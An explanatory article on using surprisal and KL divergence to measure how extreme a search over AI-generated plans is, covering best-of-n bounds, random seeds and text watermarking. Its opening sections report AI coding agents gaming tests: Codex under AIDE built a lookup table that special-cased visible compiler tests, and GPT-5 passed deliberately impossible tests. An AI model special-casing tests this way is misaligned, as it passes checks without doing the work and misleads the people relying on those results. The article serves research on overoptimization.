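# KL divergence and surprisal as measures of how extreme a search is

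## Search, surprise and divergence: the basic ideas

Surprisal and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence come from information theory, the mathematical study of information and uncertainty. Surprisal measures how improbable one outcome is under a baseline probability distribution, and KL divergence measures how far a second distribution is from that baseline.

An AI model can propose plans, such as computer programs, proofs or sequences of actions, and a search can go through many of them and return the one that scores best. Before trusting that plan, people who build and test AI systems may want to measure how extreme the search was, because strong selection on an imperfect score can find plans that score well but do little else well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that taking the top scorer can overoptimize a flawed score as the pool of candidates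 grows. Surprisal and KL divergence are two possible measures of how extreme a search was, and they can give very different values for the same search.

### The model, the search and the score

The base distribution, written p, is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs before any search or selection. For a language model, it depends on the prompt and the settings used to draw text from the model, as well as on the model itself. Hariri and colleagues point out that common settings cut off or rescale the model's raw probabilities, so two people can run the same model and have different base distributions. *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the choice of baseline as part of the measurement, because the more an observer assumes about a system beforehand, the less surprising any outcome will be.

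A search procedure is any method that uses a score to choose one output, called the plan. The procedure may return a different output each time it runs. The output distribution, written q, gives how often it returns each possible output.

The trouble starts with the specification, the score or test that determines which plan wins. It stands in for what people want, which is usually harder to write down. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, is given the job of writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Few people will read the result line by line, so a test suite scores it by feeding in sample programs and comparing the results with stored correct answers. Because the suite holds a finite number of samples, a "compiler" that recognises them and prints the stored answers will pass, even though it is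 useless for anything else. Programmers call this special-casing the tests.

This happened in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with one set of tests that the agents could see and another that they could not. On the compiler task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, steered by a search program called AIDE, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs and built a 2,900-line table matching each program to its output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier step of the same run had produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE made its selection using the visible test results, so it chose the table.

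The table is an exploit, meaning an output that scores well on the specification without doing what people meant the specification to secure. Zhao and colleagues reserve "specification" for the written description of the job, but here it means the tests, because the search is guided by them. An exploit need not involve anything like an intention to cheat. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate tricks were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote separate pieces that each passed their own test but failed when combined. One such database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

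The score alone does not distinguish an exploit from honest work, so researchers need experiments that do. Hidden tests can help, but they are also finite and can miss things. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) instead altered tests to contradict the written description, for instance by requiring a prime-number checker to report that 7 is not prime. Any program that passes such a test must be an exploit. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks drawn from real software repositories, but only 2.9% of a comparable set drawn from short programming puzzles. The probability that a model returns an exploit can therefore depend heavily on the setting.

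### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The surprisal of an output x is the negative logarithm of its probability under the base distribution:

surprisal(x) = −log p(x)

An output that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and rarer outputs have higher surprisal. The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and each extra bit of surprisal means the output is half as probable. Base e, about 2.718, gives nats, which are more convenient in calculus and common in machine learning. One nat is about 1.44 bits. An output with a surprisal of 10 nats has a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

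*A primer on information theory (for the subjectively perplexed)* (Franke, 2023) gives the usual reason for defining surprisal with a logarithm: the surprisals of independent events should add up, and logarithms turn the multiplication of probabilities into addition. Logarithms also help with language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the surprisal of the text is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. A plan of 300 tokens that average 1 nat each has a surprisal of 300 nats.

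Franke also shows with an example how much the baseline matters. Jones gives sunshine tomorrow a 60% chance and Smith gives it 10%. If the sun shines, the surprisal of that event is 0.74 bits under Jones's beliefs and 3.32 bits under Smith's. Likewise, a plan's surprisal is defined only relative to a base distribution.

Entropy is the average surprisal of outputs drawn from a distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

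The sum runs over all possible outputs. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) showed that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. With n possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum, log n, when all of them are equally likely. So entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it applies to q as well as to p.

KL divergence brings the two distributions together:

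D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times as often the search returns x as the model would write it unaided. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when the search returns every output exactly as often as the model would write it unaided, and positive otherwise. If the search can return an output that has probability zero under the base distribution, both the KL divergence and the surprisal of that output are infinite. This can happen when the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens.

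The order of the two distributions matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. In Franke's weather example, the divergence is 1.19 bits with Jones's beliefs first and 1.01 bits with Smith's first. For a search, q goes first because the outputs of interest are the ones the search returns.

### Eight plans

A small example shows how the measures differ. If a model can write only eight plans, each with probability 1/8, then every plan has a surprisal of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

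Three different searches on this model give different KL divergences. In the first, plan 5 has the highest score and the search always finds it. The output distribution puts probability 1 on plan 5 and the base distribution puts 1/8 on it, so the density ratio is 8 and the KL divergence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In the second search, plans 5 and 6 tie for the highest score and a coin flip decides between them. Each now has probability 1/2, so the density ratio for each is 4 and the KL divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the third, all eight plans tie and the search returns one at random. The output and base distributions are then identical, so the density ratio is 1 for every plan and the KL divergence is zero.

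| Search | Density ratio of the returned plan | KL divergence | Surprisal of the returned plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns plan 5 | 8 | 3 bits (2.08 nats) | 3 bits |
| Returns plan 5 or plan 6 at random | 4 | 2 bits (1.39 nats) | 3 bits |
| Returns any of the eight at random | 1 | 0 | 3 bits |

Suppose that each search returns plan 5. Someone who knows the model but sees only that plan will calculate a surprisal of 3 bits every time and cannot tell which search produced it. The KL divergence differs between the searches, but calculating it requires knowing what else each one might have returned. The two measures are equal for the first search, as for any search that always returns the same plan. A small change in the software can also change the KL divergence. If the programmer had broken the tie in the second search by always taking the lower number, the KL divergence would have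 been 3 bits instead of 2.

### Where real searches use random numbers

The KL divergence depends on how the output varies from run to run, so it matters where a search procedure uses randomness. The main families of search procedures differ in where they use it, and so do versions within one family.

Best-of-n, the simplest search method, draws n complete outputs independently from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. The only randomness is in the draws and, if ties are broken at random, in the tie-breaking.

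At each step, beam search extends a few unfinished outputs, scores the extensions and keeps only the best few. The classic version extends each output with the model's most probable continuations and uses no randomness. The version in *AIRL-S* (2025), a method for steering the reasoning of language models, samples both the initial proposals and the later steps from the model, so two runs can produce different outputs.

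Tree search keeps more options open, because it grows a tree of partial outputs and can return to a branch it had left. The best-known kind, Monte Carlo tree search, favours branches that have scored well but adds a bonus for those with few visits. In the *AIRL-S* version, a fixed formula chooses the branch, and the model then samples new steps at random from its tip. To judge each new step, the program lets the model finish the output at temperature 0, where it always writes the most probable next token. *LATTS* (2025) describes an intermediate method, a beam search that scores each step after looking a few steps ahead at temperature 0, and likens it to Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. AIDE, the program that picked the lookup table, also uses tree search, but each point in its tree is an entire body of code.

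Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by altering old ones or splicing them together, usually with random numbers used at nearly every step. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a program that chooses at random whether to extend, cut or combine candidates, then draws the parents at random with better odds for higher scorers. They justify splicing in terms of surprisal, arguing that a long text the model writes straight through will almost always have a surprisal close to the entropy of the base distribution, while a text spliced from parts of several others can fall well outside that range. They add that falling outside the range does not make a candidate correct.

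It also doesn't make a candidate an exploit, and in the eight-plan example neither number alone determines the risk of returning one. Suppose plan 5 is the exploit. The first search always returns it, the second returns it half the time and the third one time in eight, so the risk falls with the KL divergence while the surprisal stays at 3 bits. If plan 2 is the exploit instead, the surprisals and KL divergences are the same, but the first two searches never return it and the third, with a KL divergence of zero, still returns it one time in eight. In a real search nobody has a list of the exploits, only the model, the score, the plan and perhaps some knowledge of how the search works. Which number, if either, then indicates how likely the returned plan is to be an exploit?

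## How the two quantities are related

In the eight-plan example, the surprisal and the KL divergence differ by exactly the entropy of the output distribution. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence shows why:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] = −Σ q(x) log p(x) + Σ q(x) log q(x)

The first term on the right is the average surprisal of the outputs that the search returns, a quantity that textbooks such as QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* call the cross-entropy. The second is the entropy of q with its sign reversed. So, for any search:

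KL divergence = expected surprisal − entropy of q

The three searches in the example have entropies of 0, 1 and 3 bits. Subtracting these from the surprisal of 3 bits gives their KL divergences of 3, 2 and 0.

Entropy is never negative, so the KL divergence never exceeds the expected surprisal. The two are equal only when the entropy of q is zero, which means that the search always returns the same output y. The KL divergence is then −log p(y), the surprisal of y, so anyone who knows that the search is deterministic can calculate it from a single output. A programmer can therefore penalise a deterministic search for its KL divergence by subtracting the surprisal of y from its score.

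The entropy also limits how far apart the two quantities can be. If a search can return only k different plans, the entropy of q is at most log k, so a gap of 196 nats requires at least 10⁸⁵ possible plans. A model that writes long texts can easily produce that many.

The KL divergence is never greater than the average surprisal, but it can be greater than the surprisal of a single plan. Suppose a search returns plan A half the time and plan B half the time, and the model writes A with probability 1/2 and B with probability 1/1,024. The surprisals are 1 bit and 10 bits, which average 5.5 bits. The entropy of the search's distribution, q, is 1 bit, so the KL divergence is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 bits. Someone who sees only plan A will calculate a surprisal of 1 bit, well below the KL divergence.

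### The best-of-n formula

With n = 1, best-of-n returns an ordinary draw from the model, and the KL divergence is zero. With a large enough n, it nearly always returns the same top-scoring output, and intermediate values of n cover the range between these extremes.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a rough way to guess the values in between. If a search keeps drawing until an output falls in some chosen set, its KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the set's base probability. Best-of-n does something like picking from the top 1/n of the distribution, which suggests a KL divergence of log n. For a continuous distribution, where no single output has a positive probability, the exact answer is slightly lower:

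log n − (n − 1)/n

The density ratio between best-of-n and a single draw can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by score and placing them along a line from 0 to 1, worst first, with each output taking up a length equal to its base probability. A single draw from the model is then a uniformly random point on the line, with density 1 everywhere. Best-of-n picks n such points and keeps the highest. All n fall below position v with probability vⁿ, so the highest has density nvⁿ⁻¹. Because the single-draw density is 1, this is also the density ratio, and it rises from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to n at the top.

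The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log v. For the highest of n random points, log v averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The result grows slowly with n, from 1.2 nats for n = 8 to 3.86 nats for n = 128, and OpenAI notes that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which used best-of-n to select summaries written by a language model, reported values from this formula as the exact KL divergences of its searches. Several later papers did the same.

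### Why the formula is only an upper bound

A language model's outputs are discrete, and some can be quite probable. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that for such a model the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, and that the true value can be far lower.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Each output has a surprisal of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, so by the identity the KL divergence is log 2 minus the entropy of q. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

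| n | Surprisal of either output | Entropy of q | KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 128 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 3.86 |

(All values except n are in nats.)

The error comes from representing each output as a stretch of a line. In the derivation, the density ratio nvⁿ⁻¹ changes from point to point, but all the points in a stretch represent the same output, which has only one density ratio, the average of nvⁿ⁻¹ over the stretch. The formula therefore counts variation that the real outputs don't have. Averaging that variation away can only lower the KL divergence, and Beirami and colleagues worked out by how much for each stretch.

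In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derived the same bound from the data processing inequality, under which putting two distributions through the same process cannot increase the KL divergence between them. This proof also covers tied scores, if the search chooses among tied outputs in proportion to how often the model writes them. Mroueh found that the formula is exact if each output has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. A model with a finite list of outputs can only approximate that condition. Recent work such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper bound.

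How close is close enough? Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula overshoots by at most

2n(n − 1) Σ p(x)²

The sum of the squared output probabilities is the probability that two independent draws from the model are identical. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n draws, so the limit on the overshoot is four times the expected number of identical pairs. If no output has a probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1. For n = 128, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if every output has a probability below about 1 in 3 million.

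That condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. Suppose the top-scoring output has a probability of 1% and all the others are extremely rare. The limit for n = 128 is then more than 3 nats, but the actual overshoot is about 0.05.

### From many draws to a deterministic search

Let ε be the base probability of the top-scoring output. All n draws miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to zero once n is several times 1/ε. The search then returns that output almost every time, so the entropy of q is close to zero and the KL divergence approaches −log ε, the output's surprisal. When Beirami and colleagues tried models with 10 to 10,000 equally likely outputs, the KL divergence levelled off once n was about the number of outputs, while the formula kept rising. The formula's error grows roughly as log(nε).

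The KL divergence need not approach its limit smoothly as the number of draws, n, grows. One test model has five outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. With 100 draws, the search returns the second-best output 99% of the time, and the KL divergence is 1.41 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.62. The divergence stays near 1.41 nats, with the search almost always returning the second-best output, until n approaches 10,000. The search then starts to find the best output regularly, and the divergence climbs towards 9.21 nats.

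If several outputs share the top score and the search returns whichever it drew first, the search never becomes deterministic. As it draws more outputs, its KL divergence approaches the negative logarithm of the tied outputs' combined probability. This matters for software tests, which many different programs may pass. If 10% of the programs a model writes pass and the score is only pass or fail, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however many programs the search draws, even though any one passing program may have a surprisal of hundreds of nats.

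### Estimating the KL divergence from the returned plan

Calculating the exact KL divergence of best-of-n requires the probability and rank of every possible output, which nobody has for a real language model. Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimate that needs only n and the base probability of the returned output.

1. Run best-of-n and calculate the base probability ε of the output it returns, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
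2. Assume that this is the top-scoring output of all, so that its stretch of the line runs from 1 − ε to 1. The search would then return it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.
3. Work out the exact contribution of this output to the KL divergence, which is that probability times the logarithm of the density ratio.
4. For the rest of the line, use the continuous derivation, as if every other output were extremely rare.
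5. Add the two parts, and average the result over repeated runs.

Written out, the estimate from a single run is:

dₙ(ε) = [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] log {[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] / ε} + (1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n]

The estimate is almost the same as the formula when nε is tiny, meaning the search had little chance of finding this output, and almost equal to the output's surprisal, −log ε, when nε is large. For the two-output model with n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, between the true 0.46 and the formula's 0.64. For the five-output model with 100 draws, its average is within 0.001 nats of the true value. The estimate from a single run can still be far off, because in the 1% of runs that find the rare best output, it is 3.6 nats instead of 1.4.

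Beirami and colleagues proved that the estimate always lies between zero and the formula. They also proved that putting the probability of the true top-scoring output into dₙ gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, but someone running a search can't tell from it whether it has found that output. They conjectured that the practical version, which uses whatever output the search returned, is also an upper bound when averaged over runs. They did not prove this, but tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests supported it.

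The conjecture follows from terms in the paper's own proofs. The formula exceeds the true KL divergence by a sum over outputs, in which each output contributes its probability under q times a penalty for how unevenly vⁿ⁻¹ is spread over its stretch. The penalty is the KL divergence between a density proportional to vⁿ⁻¹ on that stretch and a uniform one. The formula exceeds the average estimate by a similar sum, except that each stretch moves to the top of the line and its penalty is multiplied by 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Both changes shrink the penalty, the first because vⁿ⁻¹ rises proportionally less steeply at the top. The average estimate therefore falls short of the formula by no more than the true KL divergence does, so it is an upper bound on the true KL divergence.

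There is less evidence from a real model. Beirami and colleagues tried four prompts on Gemma 9B, a language model from Google, scoring each answer either by its log-probability under the model or by its brevity. For prompts with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula gave a value much too high even at n of about 20, and the estimate was much lower. They could not list all of Gemma's outputs, so they compared the estimate with their tighter upper bound, which they calculated from 100 sampled answers. They picked the prompts by hand, so the results illustrate the effect but do not show how common it is.

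If a search draws until an output reaches a set score, the number of draws gives an estimate of the KL divergence without requiring any probabilities. When the search stops at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), which equals the KL divergence on average. For example, success on the fifth draw gives an estimate of 2.08 nats.

A related method covers soft best-of-n, in which the search draws n candidates and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary best-of-n as the limit in which the highest-scoring candidate is always picked. At the other extreme, scores have no effect and the search is equivalent to a single draw. For cases between these extremes, *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates the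 KL divergence as log n minus the entropy of the candidates' selection probabilities. This is the same identity applied to the n candidates, since log n is the surprisal of each candidate when all n are equally likely to be picked.

Phan and colleagues proved that the average of this estimate over many pools of candidates is never below the search's KL divergence, and never more than log 2 above the value that the KL divergence approaches with unlimited draws. They checked this on a model with eight outputs, which is small enough for exact calculation. When they moved the high scores from common outputs to rare ones, keeping the range of scores the same, the KL divergence in the limit of many draws became much larger. An earlier bound from Aminian and colleagues did not change, because it depends only on n, the range of scores, and the strength of the preference for high scores.

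### A 200-token plan

Suppose a model writes 200-token plans that average 1 nat of surprisal per token, and a search returns the best of 128. The returned plan has a surprisal of about 200 nats, but the KL divergence of the search is at most log 128 − 127/128, or 3.86 nats. Expected surprisal is the KL divergence plus the entropy of q, the distribution of returned plans, so the other 196 nats or so are entropy from the random draws.

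The estimate agrees. The plan's base probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, so nε is negligible and dₙ(ε) is 3.86 nats. A plan with a surprisal of 100 or 300 nats would give the same result to any practical precision. This search would need roughly 10⁸⁷ draws to come close to the deterministic limit.

Choosing more often raises the KL divergence much faster than drawing more candidates per choice. Beirami and colleagues analysed a blockwise version of best-of-n, a simple relative of beam search and tree search, in which the search draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best and repeats from there. Its KL divergence is at most the best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, times the expected number of blocks. With 128 candidates for every 20 tokens, a 200-token plan takes ten choices and the limit is 38.6 nats. With a choice at every token, the limit rises to 772 nats. That limit is no help if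 the returned plans still average 200 nats of surprisal, because the KL divergence can't exceed the average surprisal. A search that picked every token by a fixed rule, with no random draws, would have a KL divergence of exactly 200 nats in that case.

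## Which distribution counts when a search uses random numbers

Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so programmers often fix the seed to be able to repeat a run exactly. This makes it unclear which distribution to use for the search when calculating KL divergence.

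A plain sampler draws one 200-token plan from the model and returns it without scoring anything. If the seed counts as random, the output distribution is the base distribution and the KL divergence is zero. If the programmer sets the seed to 42, the program can return only one plan, so the KL divergence is the surprisal of that plan, about 200 nats. Yet nobody has optimised anything, and the program would have returned the same plan if it had picked 42 by chance.

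### Separating the seed from the selection

Let qₛ be the output distribution when the seed is s, and let q be the average of these distributions over all seeds. For any output x, the logarithm of the density ratio splits into two parts:

log [qₛ(x) / p(x)] = log [qₛ(x) / q(x)] + log [q(x) / p(x)]

Now average both sides over the outputs that seed s produces, and then over the seeds. The left side becomes the average KL divergence with the seed fixed. The last term becomes D(q‖p), because picking a seed and then an output amounts to drawing from q. The middle term becomes the mutual information between the seed S and the output X:

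I(S; X) = average over s of D(qₛ‖q)

The result, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the golden formula, is:

average of D(qₛ‖p) = D(q‖p) + I(S; X)

Mutual information also equals the entropy of q minus the average entropy of qₛ, so it measures how much learning the seed reduces uncertainty about the output. It is zero if the seed doesn't affect the output, and it equals the entropy of q if the seed determines the output. For the plain sampler, D(q‖p) is zero and the mutual information is about 200 nats, which explains the jump.

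If a score makes the search favour some plans, D(q‖p) measures that preference from how often the search returns each plan over many seeds. The mutual information describes how the random numbers determine which of the possible plans the search returns, and it can be large even when there is no score.

Suppose a model can write 2²⁰ plans, about a million, all equally likely and each with a different score. Every plan has a surprisal of 20 bits, so when the seed is fixed, any program that returns one plan per seed has a KL divergence of 20 bits from the model. When the seed is random, the best-of-n formula gives best-of-16 a KL divergence of 4 bits minus 15/16 of a nat, or about 2.65 bits. Fixing the seed adds the other 17.35 bits or so.

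| Procedure | KL divergence, seed fixed | KL divergence, seed random | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampler | 20 bits | 0 | 20 bits |
| Best-of-16 | 20 bits | 2.65 bits | 17.35 bits |
| Always returns the top-scoring plan | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 |

The mutual information falls as selection for high scores gets stronger, because the result then depends less on the random numbers. With the seed fixed, all three procedures have the same KL divergence, even though the first doesn't use the score and the third selects entirely by score.

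### Watermarked text

Text watermarking uses this split. A watermark is a hidden signal in a model's choice of words that lets the company running the model recognise the text later. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson described a method developed at OpenAI that replaces the random numbers used for sampling with pseudorandom ones computed from a secret key. When several tokens are equally probable, for example, the program takes the one with the highest value of a keyed function. The choice looks random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can add up the function's values over a long text and see that the total is suspiciously high.

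Some watermarking schemes are literally searches, since they use a random key to score tokens and pick the ones that maximise the score. The score has nothing to do with the content of the text, and a different key would favour different tokens. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme of this kind. Its core program always produces the same text from a given key and prompt, but averaged over keys, each text has exactly the probability the model gives it. The KL divergence from the model is therefore the full surprisal of the text if the key is fixed, and zero if the key is random.

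The watermark is detectable because of the mutual information between the key and the text. On two language models, Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect their watermark from 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40–50% of them. But mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the text, so the watermark is hard to detect when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. On Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, the answers had lower entropy and only about a quarter were detectable.

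In *SimpleMark*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that chooses between two tokens with equal probability. One watermark key raises the first token's probability to 60%, and another lowers it to 40%. If the two keys are equally likely, the first token's average probability is still 50%, so the averaged distribution has zero KL divergence from the model's. With either key fixed, the divergence is 0.029 bits per token, which is also the mutual information between the key and the token. Kim and colleagues proved that a watermark cannot bring the fixed-key divergence to zero and still carry a message, because if every key left the model's probabilities unchanged, the text would contain no information about the key.

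Google's watermark for its Gemini models looks even more like a search. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the program draws many candidates for each token and enters them in a knockout tournament, where the higher keyed score wins each match. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, which notionally means starting with about a billion draws. A best-of-n search with that many draws and a fixed score could have a KL divergence of nearly 20 nats per token. The tournament has none when its output distribution is averaged over seeds, because two different tokens are equally likely to win their match, so each match amounts to picking one of the pair at random.

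With three or more entrants per match, the tournament shifts probability towards rarer tokens even on average over seeds. Copies of the same token share a score, so a common token that enters twice against one rival doesn't get two independent chances to win. Dathathri and colleagues offer this version for uses where detection matters more than quality. They tested the two-entrant version on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in users' feedback. If a large KL divergence with the seed fixed were harmful in itself, a test of that size would probably have shown it.

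The average over keys is the wrong quantity for some purposes, though. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) requires its watermark to match the model's token probabilities when averaged over the key, the random information that the writer and the detector share. Kim and colleagues tested ArcMark and a similar scheme by drawing the next token 10,000 times for each of ten prompts, with and without the watermark. The best possible test would have flagged watermarked tokens 46 to 65 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. An attacker who repeatedly queries the same system gets every output under the same key, so Kim and colleagues limit the divergence for each key separately.

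Reusing a key causes a related problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that under two common watermarking schemes, a user who asks for a second answer to the same prompt can get the first one again. They prove that no watermark can preserve the model's distribution over repeated answers if the keys repeat. Likewise, if a fixed seed happens to lead a search to an exploit, running the search a hundred times with that seed will return the exploit every time.

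### Greedy and beam decoding

Greedy decoding (running a model at temperature 0) and classic beam search are deterministic, so there is no seed to average over and the KL divergence is the surprisal of the output. If a greedy text of 200 tokens averages 0.3 nats of surprisal per token, the KL divergence is 60 nats and the mutual information is zero. The 60 nats reflect a real change from ordinary sampling, which would produce that text only about once in 10²⁶ attempts instead of every time.

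Both decoders score outputs only by the model's own probability, not by a specification, so none of the 60 nats of divergence here comes from selecting outputs that pass a test or please a judge. KL divergence measures any change to the distribution, whatever the cause. Even D(q‖p), the part left after removing the effect of the seed, measures selection by the specification only if nothing else in the program has changed the distribution. For instance, a search that samples candidates at a lower temperature than the base distribution will have some KL divergence before it scores any of them.

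A change of this kind can still do damage. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, on high-school math contest problems. At low temperatures, all of them sometimes got stuck repeating the same text. With greedy decoding, one small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model it had learned from barely looped. Looping is a failure but not an exploit, because it doesn't score well on anything people asked for.

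A smaller KL divergence does not mean a better text. The deterministic decoder with the smallest KL divergence always returns the most probable output. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) discusses other researchers' exact searches for this output in machine translation models, which returned the empty string in more than half of cases. Beam search usually misses the most probable output, so its KL divergence is higher, but its translations are much better. Widening the beam beyond about five candidates can make the translations worse, even though it should bring the search closer to the most probable output.

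### Averaging over prompts

The randomness can also come from the prompts, with q defined as the distribution of a deterministic decoder's outputs over a typical stream of requests and p as the model's distribution over the same stream. But pooling the outputs can hide differences between the search and the model on individual prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the model is equally likely to answer A or B to each. A search always answers A to the first prompt and B to the second. The pooled outputs are half A and half B for both the model and the search, so the KL divergence is zero. If A is an exploit for the first prompt and B for the second, the search returns an exploit every time, while the model does so half the time.

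Keeping each output together with its prompt avoids this. The KL divergence between the two distributions over prompt–output pairs is the average of the divergences for the individual prompts, which is 1 bit in the example. For greedy decoding, the divergence is the average surprisal of the outputs, so varying the prompts doesn't eliminate it.

An average over prompts still doesn't show how the divergence is spread among them. If a search has no effect on the outputs for 99 prompts and a divergence of 100 nats on the hundredth, the average is 1 nat, the same as for a search with a divergence of 1 nat on every prompt. Most of the looping models looped more on harder problems, so divergence may also be concentrated on hard prompts. Someone who cares about one difficult task needs the divergence for that task.

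### Is KL divergence only a matter of description?

One objection is that KL divergence depends on what the observer treats as random, so it seems to be a property of how someone describes the procedure, not of the plan. The sampler with seed 42 returns the same plan whether an observer calculates its KL divergence as 0 or 200 nats. Surprisal doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the plan and the base distribution.

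KL divergence and a guarantee that a search will rarely return an exploit both describe a distribution over plans, not a single plan. "Rarely" means with low probability, so the guarantee depends on what is random in the search. Suppose exploits make up one millionth of the base distribution. A plain sampler with a randomly chosen seed has zero divergence from that distribution and a one-in-a-million chance of returning an exploit. With the seed fixed at 42, the program returns the same plan every time, and its divergence could be 200 nats whether or not that plan is an exploit. The larger figure is relevant if an adversary knows the seed and can arrange for the plan it produces to be an exploit. Otherwise it is needlessly pessimistic.

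Anyone who quotes a KL divergence as evidence of safety has to state what is random, and the source of that randomness must not depend on which outputs are exploits. Kuditipudi and colleagues rely on a similar condition in their watermark test, whose error rate holds only for text written independently of the key. For a search, the condition fails if someone runs the sampler with 1,000 seeds, keeps the highest-scoring plan and reports only the winning seed. If the seed is treated as random, the published program looks like a plain sampler with a KL divergence of zero. But best-of-1,000 sampling actually chose the plan, and its KL divergence could be as high as 5.9 nats.

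The KL divergence of zero assumes truly random numbers. A sampler with a 64-bit seed can return at most 2⁶⁴ plans, so the entropy of q is at most 64 bits, or 44 nats. If those plans average 200 nats of surprisal, the KL divergence is at least 156 nats, even if the seed is chosen blindly and every value is equally likely. *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) addresses the same gap between real and ideal randomness by treating its keyed numbers as random, on the grounds that the key is random or that a truly random function could replace the generator.

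Cryptography gives a better reason to ignore the 156 nats. Suppose a fast program could recognise exploits, and the sampler returned them noticeably more often than it would with truly random numbers. Anyone could then use that program to tell the generator's numbers from random ones, which a cryptographic generator is designed to prevent. The argument doesn't cover exploits that no fast program can recognise, or the simpler generators that many samplers use. In those cases, treating the seed as random depends on assuming that any patterns in the generator's output are unrelated to the exploits.

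## Why a high or low surprisal is hard to read

Using surprisal doesn't require deciding what counts as random, but a given value is hard to interpret. A surprisal of 200 nats is ordinary for a 200-token plan from the model in the earlier examples, even without any search. A plan of the same length with a surprisal of 20 nats would be much more unusual.

### A thousand tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the base distribution covers sequences of 1,000 independent tosses. Each head adds 0.152 bits of surprisal and each tail adds 3.322 bits, so a sequence with k tails has a surprisal of about

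152 + 3.17k bits

The average number of tails is 100, and a sequence with 100 tails has a surprisal of 469 bits, which is the entropy of the distribution. About 95% of random sequences have between 81 and 119 tails, and therefore a surprisal between 409 and 529 bits.

The sequences with a surprisal close to the entropy form the typical set. Almost every long draw falls in this set because its surprisal is the sum of many independent contributions, so by the law of large numbers the average per toss is close to its expected value. Information theorists call this the asymptotic equipartition property.

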